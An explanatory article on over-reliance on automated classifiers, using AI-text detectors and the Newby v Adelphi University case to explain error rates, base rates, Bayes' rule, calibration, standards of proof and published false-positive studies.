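# Over-reliance on automated decision tools and the case for human review of imperfect classifiers

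## What classifiers produce and what over-reliance on them means

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories. It might label a tax return "suspicious", a scan "tumour" or an essay "written by AI". Hospitals, government agencies and universities use classifiers to help decide whom to treat, investigate, refuse or punish. All classifiers make mistakes, and organisations commonly keep a person in the process who can reject the output. Over-reliance occurs when that person follows a wrong output but could have known better. Research on the problem began in the early 1980s with industrial plants and aircraft. A newer setting is the use of AI-text detectors, classifiers that estimate whether an AI model wrote a text.

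In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in an essay for a course on world civilisation. His lecturer, Micah Oelze, ran it through the commercial service Turnitin, whose AI-text detector gave it a score of 100%. Oelze marked the essay zero, met Newby, and reported him the same day to the university's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe. *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the ruling that ended Newby's lawsuit, describes what followed. Newby, who is autistic and had worked on the essay with a tutor from a university support programme, denied using AI and pointed to two other detectors that had put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. In December Lacombe notified him that Oelze had found him responsible and that he must attend a plagiarism workshop. Oelze then wrote to Newby that he had expected Lacombe's office to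 make its own decision. Newby appealed, and Lacombe rejected the appeal two days later. In January 2026 the judge annulled the finding.

Oelze had reasons besides the Turnitin score to suspect AI use. According to the Long Island newspaper Newsday, he told the court that 100% was the highest score he had seen on Turnitin but that he had not treated it as "conclusive proof". He also considered the writing more sophisticated than he would expect from someone in their first year. In his view, the essay wandered from the subject of the course, omitted required details and cited works he had not assigned. The ruling did not settle whether AI wrote the essay.

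### From a score to a decision

A classifier combines measurable features of a case into one number, the score. For AI-text detectors, the main feature is how predictable the words are. When it launched its detector, Turnitin (2023) explained that a language model tends to keep picking a highly probable next word, while people write less consistently. The software cut each submission into overlapping segments of a few hundred words to capture every sentence in context. It gave each sentence a value between 0 (human) and 1 (AI), then averaged across the segments to estimate how much of the document AI had written.

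The product has changed since, but the percentage still describes an amount of text. Turnitin's current guide for instructors, *Using the AI Writing Report*, defines it as the share of "qualifying text" (prose sentences in a longer piece of writing) that the model identifies as likely AI-generated. So 100% on Newby's essay meant that the model had identified all of the qualifying text as likely AI-generated. A hurried reader could take it for a 100% probability that the student had cheated, which the software does not compute. A score of 40% is likewise an estimate of how much of the essay came from AI, and does not measure how sure anyone should be. According to the launch document, results for texts of only a few hundred words would be mostly all or nothing, because the software had a single segment to work with. It could therefore mark a mixed text as entirely AI-written.

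A threshold turns the score into a flag. Turnitin now sets one at 20%. At or above it, the instructor sees the score and the highlighted passages. From 1% to 19%, the instructor sees only an asterisk, because the company's testing found more false alarms in that range. Setting a threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. A higher one flags fewer innocent writers but lets more AI text through. If the scores of human and AI texts overlap at all, no threshold eliminates both kinds of mistake. In 2023, Turnitin said it would probably miss up to 15% of AI-written text in order to keep false alarms on human writing below 1%.

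Then a person or an office turns the flag into a decision. Turnitin tells instructors that its percentage should not be the sole basis for action against a student, and that it is up to them and their institution to judge whether misconduct occurred. At Adelphi it is hard to tell who made that decision, because Oelze believed that Lacombe's office would weigh the file and decide, while Lacombe's notice attributed the finding to Oelze.

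### The four possible outcomes

Any flag is either right or wrong, and so is any absence of a flag. That gives four outcomes.

| | AI wrote the text | A person wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector flags it** | True positive | False positive |
| **The detector does not flag it** | False negative | True negative |

The standard error rates come from reading down the columns. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the classifier flags:

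false positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

The false negative rate is the share of real cases that it fails to flag:

false negative rate = false negatives ÷ (false negatives + true positives)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a classifier flags, and it equals one minus the false negative rate. Suppose people wrote 500 essays and AI wrote 100, and a detector flags 5 of the human-written essays and 85 of the AI-written ones. Its false positive rate is 5/500, or 1%. Its false negative rate is 15/100, or 15%, so its sensitivity is 85%. The share of flagged essays that AI really wrote depends on both these error rates and how common AI-written essays are.

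Vendors' figures do not always fit the table this neatly. Turnitin's rate of under 1% referred to fully human-written text. Its 15% seems to refer to the amount of AI text missed within a document, since the company's example was a document scored at 50% that might contain as much as 65% AI writing. Reading it as the share of AI-written essays that go entirely undetected would be a mistake. Both figures came from Turnitin's own laboratory data, and the company acknowledged that results in real use would differ.

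A more basic difficulty in any single case is that the lecturer can see which row the essay is in but is still trying to find out which column. The column for Newby's essay is still unknown.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and plain agreement

Researchers agree on the rough meaning of over-reliance but define it differently in detail. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure people's reliance on AI, defines over-reliance broadly as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition that compares the person's judgement before and after the advice. A person over-relies only if their first judgement was right, the advice was wrong, and they switched. Sticking with a wrong first judgement after receiving correct advice is called "incorrect self-reliance".

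The gap between the two definitions matters when a lecturer has no view of the essay before seeing the score. If the lecturer then accepts a false flag, that is over-reliance under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, because there was no correct first judgement to abandon. Neither result is quite satisfactory, and it seems fairer to ask whether the lecturer could have known better, for instance by looking at drafts or talking to the student about the argument. If such evidence was available and the lecturer ignored it, that is over-reliance. If none was available, the fault lies with the tool or with whoever decided to use it for this purpose.

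Frequent agreement with a tool is weak evidence of over-reliance, because users should often agree with a good tool. Suppose a detector classifies 95 out of 100 essays correctly. One lecturer agrees with it 95 times, overrules its five errors, and makes no mistakes. A second lecturer also agrees 95 times, but overrules five correct outputs and accepts all five errors, making ten mistakes. A third accepts all 100 outputs without reading any essays and makes five mistakes, fewer than the second.

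That third lecturer shows that good results do not prove appropriate reliance either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* calls following an accurate system in everything "compliance", and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A lecturer who merely complies adds nothing to the detector's accuracy, and if the detector gets worse, so do the lecturer's decisions.

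Agreement is also ambiguous because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, a simple record of accepted and rejected outputs does not separate people whom the output swayed from people who already held the same view. Oelze is a good example. He had already thought an earlier piece of Newby's sounded like AI text, and he listed faults in the second essay that anyone could check without software. The score may only have confirmed what he thought, or it may have coloured his reading of everything else. It is impossible to tell which without a record of his opinion from before he saw the 100% score.

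### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Over-reliance describes what a person did in a particular case, and automation bias is one explanation of why. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe people who favour automated recommendations over their own judgement even when contradictory and more accurate information is available. Some researchers distinguish this from "complacency", which means paying less attention while a machine runs. Others think the two overlap too much to separate, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. The tendency can be present even when nothing goes wrong, as when a lecturer stops reading at the score and happens to be right.

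Reliance on automated aids can lead to two kinds of error, which the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguished in *Automation*, a report to NASA. An error of commission happens when someone follows an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information. An error of omission happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it.

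With a detector, a commission error starts with a false positive. For example, the detector wrongly flags an essay, and the lecturer reports the student without opening the student's dated drafts. An omission error starts with a false negative. For example, the detector flags nothing in an essay that cites nonexistent books, and the lecturer, who would once have checked the references, gives it a good mark. In both examples, the lecturer adds to the program's mistake by not checking the evidence. Turnitin's asterisk can lead to omission errors because a busy marker may read "no score shown" as "no AI found", although the symbol appears only when the model has detected something.

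Commission errors are easier to notice than omission errors. A student accused because of a commission error may appeal and, in rare cases, sue. An omission error gives nobody a reason to complain, so a university that judges its detector by complaints will hear little about the essays the detector missed.

### Where the ideas came from

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate. Usually the operator must watch the system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so the operator is out of practice in an emergency, when the work is hardest.

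Bainbridge's point about monitoring applies most directly to classifiers. An organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, then asks the person to check the machine's work. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since a person whose judgement was not good enough to make the decisions has no clear basis for choosing which of the machine's decisions to accept. Lecturers are in a similar position. Many turn to detectors because they cannot reliably recognise AI writing by eye, and are then told to use their own judgement on the result. The parallel is imperfect, because a lecturer can gather evidence that is not available to the detector, such as drafts or a conversation, and has days to do so, while a plant operator may have seconds.

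In the 1990s Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher then working with NASA's Ames Research Center, named the problem "automation bias". In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline-style "glass cockpits", where screens replace the old dials and computers handle navigation, fuel calculations and fault detection. Skitka warned that aids meant to reduce human error may not remove it, and may create new kinds of error and new opportunities to make them.

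Parasuraman and Riley (1997) divided the ways people deal with automation into four categories. "Use" is voluntarily switching a system on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much. "Disuse" is neglecting it, which they commonly traced to false alarms, often because designers ignored how rare the dangerous condition was when they set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events. "Abuse" is designers and managers automating a task without due regard for how it affects the performance of the people who remain. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of misuse in which the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Its example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

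Misuse and disuse correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance, though disuse usually means giving up on a tool altogether, while under-reliance can occur in a single case. Abuse has no counterpart in the newer vocabulary, where most definitions concern one person and one piece of advice. This is a loss, because under the term "abuse" part of the responsibility falls on the people who bought the tool and decided what work to leave to its user.

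### Human review and human oversight

Human review is easy to confuse with human oversight. Human review is a person's examination of a particular case, before or after a decision, with power to change the outcome. A lecturer who rereads a flagged essay and can drop the matter is reviewing the case, and so is an appeal panel. Human oversight is the wider arrangement by which people monitor an automated system, correct it and can stop it. At a university, it would include counting how many flags are overturned on appeal, deciding what score justifies a conversation with a student, and having the authority to switch the detector off.

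Adelphi had an appeal stage, and Lacombe told Newby that a group of faculty had reviewed the report. But Marber found that the officer who issued the determination was also in charge of the appeal, and that he had failed to consider the results from the other two detectors. Oversight was also limited when Turnitin released its detector in April 2023. The company told customers of its main products that it could not yet suppress the indicator for anyone, so a university that doubted the scores could tell its lecturers to ignore them but could not remove them from the screen.

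## How likely a flagged case is to be a real one

When a detector flags an essay, the lecturer needs to know how likely it is that AI wrote it. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real ones. It depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, the share of all cases that are real ones.

### Counting the flags

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays and AI wrote 1,000 of them, a base rate of 10%. The university's detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It therefore flags 900 of the AI-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 that people wrote. Of the 990 flags, 900 are right, which gives a positive predictive value of 90.9%.

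Now suppose AI wrote only 2% of the essays. The same detector flags 180 of the 200 AI-written essays and 98 of the 9,800 human ones, so about 65% of its flags are right. If its false positive rate is 4% instead of 1%, it flags 392 human essays and only about 31% of its flags are right, so a lecturer who believed every flag would be wrong about twice as often as right.

| Share of essays AI wrote | Flags that are right, at 1% false positives | Flags that are right, at 4% false positives |
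|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 19% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |
| 10% | 91% | 71% |
| 30% | 97% | 91% |
| 50% | 99% | 96% |

The detector's false positive rate of 1% is the share of human-written essays that it flags (90 out of 9,000). A lecturer looking at a flagged essay needs to know the share of flagged essays that are human-written, which is 90 out of 990, or about 9%. Confusing the two leads people to think that a flagged student is 99% likely to be guilty. In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, an argument against using detectors in education, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) describe this misreading as pervasive. With this detector, 99% of flags would be right only if AI had written slightly more than half of all the essays.

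Improving the detector's sensitivity does little for an accused student. If it caught every AI-written essay, the share of correct flags at a 10% base rate would rise only from 90.9% to 91.7%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise the share to 95.2%.

### Bayes' rule

The general formula behind these counts is Bayes' rule. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate:

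probability that AI wrote a flagged essay = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of all essays that are AI-written and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are human-written and flagged. In the example, this gives 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.009), or 90.9% again.

The rule is easier to use in odds. Divide the probability that AI wrote the flagged essay by the probability that a person did, and the bottom line cancels out:

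odds after the flag = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × *s* ÷ *f*

The first fraction is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the case is real than if it is not. Here the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, so the odds after the flag are 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, which means 10 chances in 11 that the case is real. At a base rate of 2%, the prior odds are 1 to 49, and the same flag raises them only to 90 to 49.

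This form separates the detector's contribution from the prior odds. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 90, whether AI use is rare or common. The absence of a flag multiplies them by about a tenth (0.10 ÷ 0.99), which leaves roughly a 1% chance that AI wrote an unflagged essay when the base rate is 10%. No amount of such evidence gives certainty. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a text could prove AI authorship by itself only if no person could possibly have written it, which is a very bold claim to make about ordinary prose.

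### Why the base rate is hard to know

Nobody watches students write essays at home, so nobody can count how many used AI. Bassett and colleagues conclude that the probability behind a flag can never be known in practice. The obvious workaround is to count flags, but the count mixes true and false ones. If the detector flags a share *q* of all essays, then

base rate = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

In the example *q* is 9.9%, and the formula correctly returns a base rate of 10%. But suppose the false positive rate on this university's essays is 4%. The same 990 flags would then imply a base rate of about 6.9%, and only 62% of the flags would be right. The university would see the same list of flagged essays in both cases.

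To tell them apart, it needs an independent measurement of the error rates. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this for the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They treated every flag on a page collected before 2022 as a false positive, because language models had written very little of the web by then, and they estimated sensitivity from texts of known origin. After correcting for both kinds of error, they estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. A university with an archive of old essays could measure its false positive rate the same way. Bassett and colleagues object that today's students may write differently because they have read a great deal of AI text, and an archive cannot rule that out. It would still be better evidence than a vendor's average false positive rate for students elsewhere.

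The base rate of AI use can be high even where AI is banned. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants had to declare that they had not used generative AI. GPTZero classed 29.4% of the 2025 essays as AI-written with high confidence. At the same setting, it flagged at most 0.3% of essays in each year before ChatGPT, so false positives can explain very little of the 2025 figure.

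However, 29.4% is only one estimate of the base rate. The 2025 share rose to 53.7% when Isley and colleagues also counted essays that GPTZero classed as a mixture of human and AI writing, and accepted lower confidence. Some of that gap is error, and some comes from a looser definition of AI use. A university has to decide what counts as AI use before it can estimate how common it is. It also can't assume that a figure from admissions essays applies to a weekly assignment, where students have different reasons and opportunities to use AI.

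### What calibration would add

An essay that barely reached the threshold gets the same flag as one with the highest possible score. Suppose that 700 of the 990 flagged essays in the example scored near the top and that only 5 of those were false positives. The other 85 false positives would be among the 290 essays near the threshold. Overall, 90.9% of the flags would be right, but the share would be more than 99% for the high-scoring essays and only about 71% for those near the threshold.

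A calibrated score would distinguish the two groups. When a score is calibrated, about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out to be real. Turnitin's percentage describes an amount of text, not a probability. Other detectors give a score meant as a probability, but, as Schnell explains, a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may not be calibrated in a classroom where AI use is rarer.

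The correction can be large. In a collection that is half AI-written, a calibrated score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1. The prior odds there are even, so the likelihood ratio is also 49. In a class where AI wrote 2% of the essays, the prior odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying them by 49 gives even odds, so an essay scored at 98% would have a 50% chance of being AI-written.

That calculation also assumes the students write like the people in the original collection. If they do not, changing the base rate is not enough. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh text, found that a detector could still rank new human writing correctly when its threshold no longer worked. A university that wanted calibrated probabilities would have to check them on essays of known origin from its own students, and keep checking as writing habits and AI models changed.

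### Forty essays by one student

So far we have assumed that each essay has a different author. But a student may submit 40 essays over a degree, and an honest student could be falsely flagged on any of them. If the false positive rate is 1% and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through all 40 without a flag is 0.99^40, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance of at least one false flag. At a false positive rate of 4%, that chance rises to about 80%. A university that screens every essay should therefore expect to falsely flag many honest students at some point, even if the false positive rate is low.

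Independence means that a false flag on one essay doesn't make a false flag on the next more likely. That would be surprising if the detector were reacting to a student's usual style. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared more than 135,000 academic manuscripts by non-native English writers with versions polished by human editors. The author and content stayed the same, but the editing changed the scores from most of the 13 detectors tested, raising them on some and lowering them on others. Scores therefore depend partly on style, which students carry from one essay to the next.

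If 1,000 honest students each write 40 essays, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 400 false flags. If the errors are independent, about 330 students are flagged, most of them only once. But the average would also be 1% if 50 of the students each had a false positive rate of 20% and the rest had a rate of zero. Those 50 would get about eight false flags each. An integrity officer who sees a third or fourth flag against the same student is likely to think the case is getting stronger. But in the second case, an honest student who has already been flagged once has a 20% chance of being flagged again on the next essay, so a second flag multiplies the odds by 4.5 (0.90 ÷ 0.20), not by the 90 that the average rate implies (0.90 ÷ 0.01).

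Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, proves that a detector with a low average false positive rate can still flag most of some students' honest work. The proof uses the statistical distance between two sources of text, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never produce the same text. A detector's flag rates on two sources can differ by no more than this distance. If a student's writing is within 0.05 of AI output and the detector catches 90% of AI essays, it must flag at least 85% of that student's honest work. With an average false positive rate of 1%, up to about 1.2% of honest students could be in that position. Garland acknowledges that nobody has measured how many students write so much like an AI model.

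The admissions essays offer some evidence against heavy clustering. GPTZero's loosest setting flagged 1.4% of the essays from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and 6.4% of the applicants, each of whom had submitted at least five. If the errors were independent, about 6.8% of applicants would have been flagged. If the same few people had received all the flags, the figure would have been much closer to 1.4%. These were applicants to one selective programme, though, and five essays are too few to show much about a whole degree. A university could run the same check by counting how many of each student's old essays the detector flags.

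### A second detector

Lecturers sometimes run a flagged essay through another detector for confirmation. If the second detector has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, a second flag multiplies the odds by another 90, from 10:1 to 900:1. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, the second flag leaves the odds at 10:1. Real pairs of detectors fall somewhere in between, and knowing each detector's error rates is not enough to work out where.

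Bassett and colleagues compare agreement between detectors to agreement among phrenologists. A 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell recounts, gives the comparison some support. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and all seven flagged the same 18. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the expected number of essays flagged by all seven would have been at most three. Those 18 essays had especially predictable wording, a feature that several early detectors relied on.

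However, Visokay and colleagues found a pair of detectors whose false positives were independent. One had learned from labelled examples, and the other compared how predictable the text was to two language models. On 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, they jointly flagged 5,278 pages, against 5,422 expected by chance. So detectors that work differently can supply separate evidence, at least on web pages. But when the same study tested two detectors from the same developer on AI-written text, their errors were correlated. One missed 36% of the texts that the other had missed and only 4% of those that the other had caught. A lecturer who does not know how two products work, or whether they have the same weakness on student essays, should not treat the second product's result as independent evidence.

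A university that gives weight to a second detector's flag should also give some weight to a second detector's failure to flag. Turnitin gave Orion Newby, the Adelphi student, a result of 100%, but two other detectors gave 0%. If all three had the example's error rates and their errors were independent, the two clear results would reduce odds of 10 to 1 to about 1 to 10. Nobody has established either condition for those tools, and a student can try many detectors and submit only the favourable results.

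### How sure is sure enough

A probability does not settle what to do. That also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the student is guilty, C_FP the cost of sanctioning an innocent student and C_FN the cost of missing a real case. Correct decisions count as costing nothing. Sanctioning then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and letting the matter drop has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Sanctioning is the cheaper choice only if

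*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a wrongful sanction is 20 times as bad as a missed case. The bar for a sanction is then 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%, and the flag in the example gives only 90.9%. The counts lead to the same answer. Sanctioning all 990 flagged students would punish 90 innocent ones, for a total harm of 90 × 20 = 1,800 units, while dropping every case would miss 900 real ones, for a total harm of 900. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, this way of modelling standards of proof goes back to papers by the legal scholars Kaplan and Cullison in the late 1960s.

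The rule requires odds of 20 to 1 that the student used AI, and the flag gives odds of 10 to 1. Further evidence, perhaps from drafts or an interview, would meet the requirement if it were twice as probable for a student who had used AI as for one who had not. The rule also requires different odds for different actions. Asking an honest student to talk about an essay harms them much less than failing them in the course, so a flag may justify the conversation even when it is too weak to justify the penalty.

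The *p* in the rule is the probability of misconduct, which may be lower than the probability that AI produced the words. Schnell distinguishes the claim that AI produced a text from the claims that a particular person used the AI and that doing so broke a rule. If one in ten of the correctly flagged students had permission to use AI, the probability of misconduct in the example would fall from 90.9% to about 82%.

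Many universities use the "balance of probabilities" as their standard, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not. Under the rule, this 50% bar treats a wrongful sanction as no worse than a missed case. With a likelihood ratio of 90, a flag meets the standard whenever AI wrote more than about 1.1% of the essays, and a university may have good reason to believe that much without knowing the exact figure. Bassett and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a detector score cannot meet even this standard because the base rate is unknown. Their argument is stronger against the higher bar of 95%, which requires a base rate of about 18%, or 47% if the false positive rate is really 4%. A university would need to know a lot about its students and its detector before it could rely on either figure.

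### Who should set the ratio

The twenty-to-one ratio is only an illustration, and no measurement could produce the right number. The right ratio depends on how a university weighs a failed course, a disciplinary record or a lost visa against the unfairness to honest classmates and the harm to the value of its degrees. A panel applies some ratio even if it never chose one. If it convicts once it is 60% sure of guilt, it is treating a wrongful sanction as one and a half times as bad as a missed case.

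*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, says that turning a standard of proof into a number is partly an institutional matter. That seems right for universities too. If lecturers each chose their own ratio, two students with the same evidence against them could get different outcomes. A software company cannot weigh the interests involved on the university's behalf, and its default threshold is not a standard of proof. The university is better placed to set the standard, after hearing from students as well as staff, and should publish it before applying it to anyone.

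In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose that an institution set a "policy cap", a maximum false positive rate such as 0.5%, and adjust the detector's threshold to stay below it. They recommend a strict cap in education. The cap limits how many honest students a detector flags, but it does not by itself determine the probability that a flagged student is guilty. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, with sensitivity still at 90% and a base rate of 2%, only about 79% of flags would be right. A university therefore needs a separate standard for acting on flags as well as a limit on false ones.

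### Can statistics about a group show that one person is guilty?

Some people object to the whole approach, however carefully the numbers are set. In a standard thought experiment, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and there is no evidence of which one took no part. Any given prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, well above the 95% bar, but most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis. Puzzles like this make up the "proof paradox", which Ross's *Recent work on the proof paradox* connects with practical questions about DNA evidence. A student might similarly complain of being punished because most people with a flag like theirs cheated.

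One reply is that all evidence is like this. An eyewitness also has an error rate, and believing one means relying on how often such witnesses are right. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) gives this reply to the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who thought that courts should insist on some individualised evidence. The reply shows that no sharp line separates statistical evidence from other evidence, but it does not explain why the prisoner case seems so much worse than convicting on a good witness's word. The article concedes that defenders of probabilistic proof have generally struggled with such puzzles.

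Bayes' rule suggests part of an explanation. In the prison yard, the case against each prisoner rests entirely on the prior odds of 99 to 1, with no evidence about the individual. In the 10,000-essay example, the prior odds favour the student by 9 to 1, and the flag reverses them. The flag depends on the essay this student handed in, so it is more like a fallible witness than the headcount in the yard. The equivalent of the prison yard would be a course in which AI wrote 96% of the essays. Every student would be over the 95% bar before anyone read their essays, and punishing them all would plainly be unjust. It would also remove any reason to be honest, since honest students would get the same penalty.

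The reply is weaker for students whose style tends to trigger false flags. Some philosophers hold that evidence should be "sensitive" to the facts, meaning roughly that it would not exist if the person were innocent. A flag usually passes this test when the detector rarely flags the student's honest work. If the detector flags most of that work, an honest essay would probably have been flagged too, so the flag is hardly evidence about this essay.

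The university must also choose which group supplies the base rate. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) notes that the legal scholars Allen and Pardo see this "reference class" problem as limiting the value of statistical models in court. It is a practical problem for universities too. Isley and colleagues found at least one AI-written essay in 69.3% of international applications in 2025, against 38.6% of domestic ones. Suppose that on one course, AI wrote 20% of one group's essays and 10% of another's. With the example's detector, the probability that AI wrote a flagged essay would be 95.7% for a student in the first group and 90.9% for one in the second. If the university required a probability of 95% to punish a student, it would punish the first and clear the second on identical evidence, because of what other people had done. It can avoid this by using the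 same base rate for everyone. The probabilities would be somewhat less accurate, but fairness seems worth that loss of accuracy here.

A student's own record raises a similar difficulty, because it is weaker evidence that the student used AI on a particular piece of work than that they sometimes use it. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which a previous conviction has a likelihood ratio of 74 for the claim that someone committed *some* burglary, but only 40 for the claim that he committed the one at issue. The same gap appears in the admissions data, where 56% of applicants in 2025 had at least one flagged essay but GPTZero flagged only 29.4% of the essays.

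Hunt and Mostyn (2019), a mathematician and an English judge, argue that the laws of probability help fact-finders avoid contradicting themselves, although they do not think probabilistic reasoning is sufficient or even necessary for good fact-finding. A panel can accept this and still refuse to punish anyone on a flag alone. But if it treats the flag as evidence, it cannot consistently give the flag the same weight when 2% of students use AI as when 30% do.

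## How often AI-text detectors are wrong, and on whose writing

The best commercial detectors now flag fewer than 1% of texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. They flag far more of what people have written since, but nobody knows how much of that is error, because AI may have helped with some of it. Some free detectors are much worse, and one flagged nearly every human manuscript in a large test. A false positive rate therefore means little without the detector's name, version and threshold, and the kind of writing it scored.

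### Measuring how predictable the wording is

There are two main ways to build a detector. One relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next "token", which is a word or part of one). The model can also do this for a text that already exists, by working through it and recording the probability it would have given to each word that actually came next. The average gives a measure called entropy:

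entropy = −(1/*N*) × Σ log P(word *i*, given the words before it)

Here *N* is the number of words. Perplexity is the exponential of entropy. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. AI text tends to have low perplexity. For *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) took Czech texts, mostly from newspapers and magazines, and had an AI model write counterparts. The human texts had an average entropy of 3.30 and the AI texts 2.14, or perplexities of about 27 and 8.5.

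A detector of this kind flags texts whose perplexity falls below a threshold, but some human writing is predictable too. Abstracts of Czech theses from 2020 and 2021 had an average entropy of only 2.34. A threshold halfway between the two averages for the newspaper collection would flag most of these abstracts.

Some detectors add a second measure, burstiness. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, describe it as variation in sentence length and structure, which tends to be low in AI text. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero uses both measures, but defines burstiness as how much the predictability of the words varies across a text.

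### Training on examples

In the other design, developers train a classifier on a large collection of human and AI texts and leave it to find the patterns that tell them apart. Turnitin's detector works this way. Turnitin says in its FAQ that nobody explicitly programmed the model to measure perplexity or burstiness, and it concedes that individual predictions may not have a simple explanation. Pangram, another commercial detector, is also a trained classifier. Its developers try to reduce false positives through "hard-negative mining", in which they find human texts that the classifier mislabels as AI and use them in further training.

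A trained classifier can rely on an irrelevant feature of the text. Al Ali and colleagues built one that correctly classified 71.6% of essays by Czech schoolchildren. They then found that the essays contained an unusual character, the non-breaking space, and when they replaced it with an ordinary space, accuracy fell to 42.4%. The classifier had apparently learned to treat rare characters as a sign of human writing. It also did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, wrongly flagging 66.2% of the thesis abstracts as AI-written, compared with 0.3% of human texts like those in its training data.

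Stray text can also change a commercial detector's result. Before their main analysis of admissions essays, Isley and colleagues removed headers and copies of the essay questions, which changed the detector's label on 1,015 essays (2.7%). Of those, 865 went from AI to not AI. A lecturer who uploads an essay with its cover sheet and the assignment question may get a different result from one who uploads the essay alone.

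A buyer can't tell from a detector's design how accurate it is. Park and colleagues ran 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written between 2018 and 2022. Four simple measures of word probability flagged at least 99.8% of them as AI-written. Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two language models, flagged almost none. The three trained classifiers flagged 17%, 88% and 93%. All the detectors ran at default settings, and some might have done better with a threshold chosen for academic prose. The test included no texts known to be AI-written, so it doesn't show how much AI text Binoculars would miss.

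### Tests on writing from before ChatGPT

Researchers usually measure false positives on old texts. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 passages from before 2020 in six genres. They had four AI models write counterparts of similar length and content, then tested three commercial detectors and a free classifier trained on text from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The table gives the share of human passages that each tool wrongly flagged.

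| Genre (number of human passages) | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Free classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (200) | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews (100) | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 52% |
| Blogs (200) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 65% |
| News (300) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Résumés (192) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 69% |
| Novels (1,000) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53% |

The commercial detectors made most of their errors on reviews, which were the shortest texts. These figures make the detectors look somewhat more accurate than they would be in use. Jabarian and Imas gave each detector the threshold that best separated human from AI text in each genre, and chose it using the same passages on which they measured its errors, which a lecturer with one essay to mark cannot do. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels.

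False positives remained rare with a single threshold of 0.5, at 0% for Pangram, 0.1% for Originality.ai and 0.7% for GPTZero. But Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by the AI model Claude Opus 4, compared with at most 4.4% in any genre with the tailored thresholds. The corpus contained no student essays, and half of it was novels.

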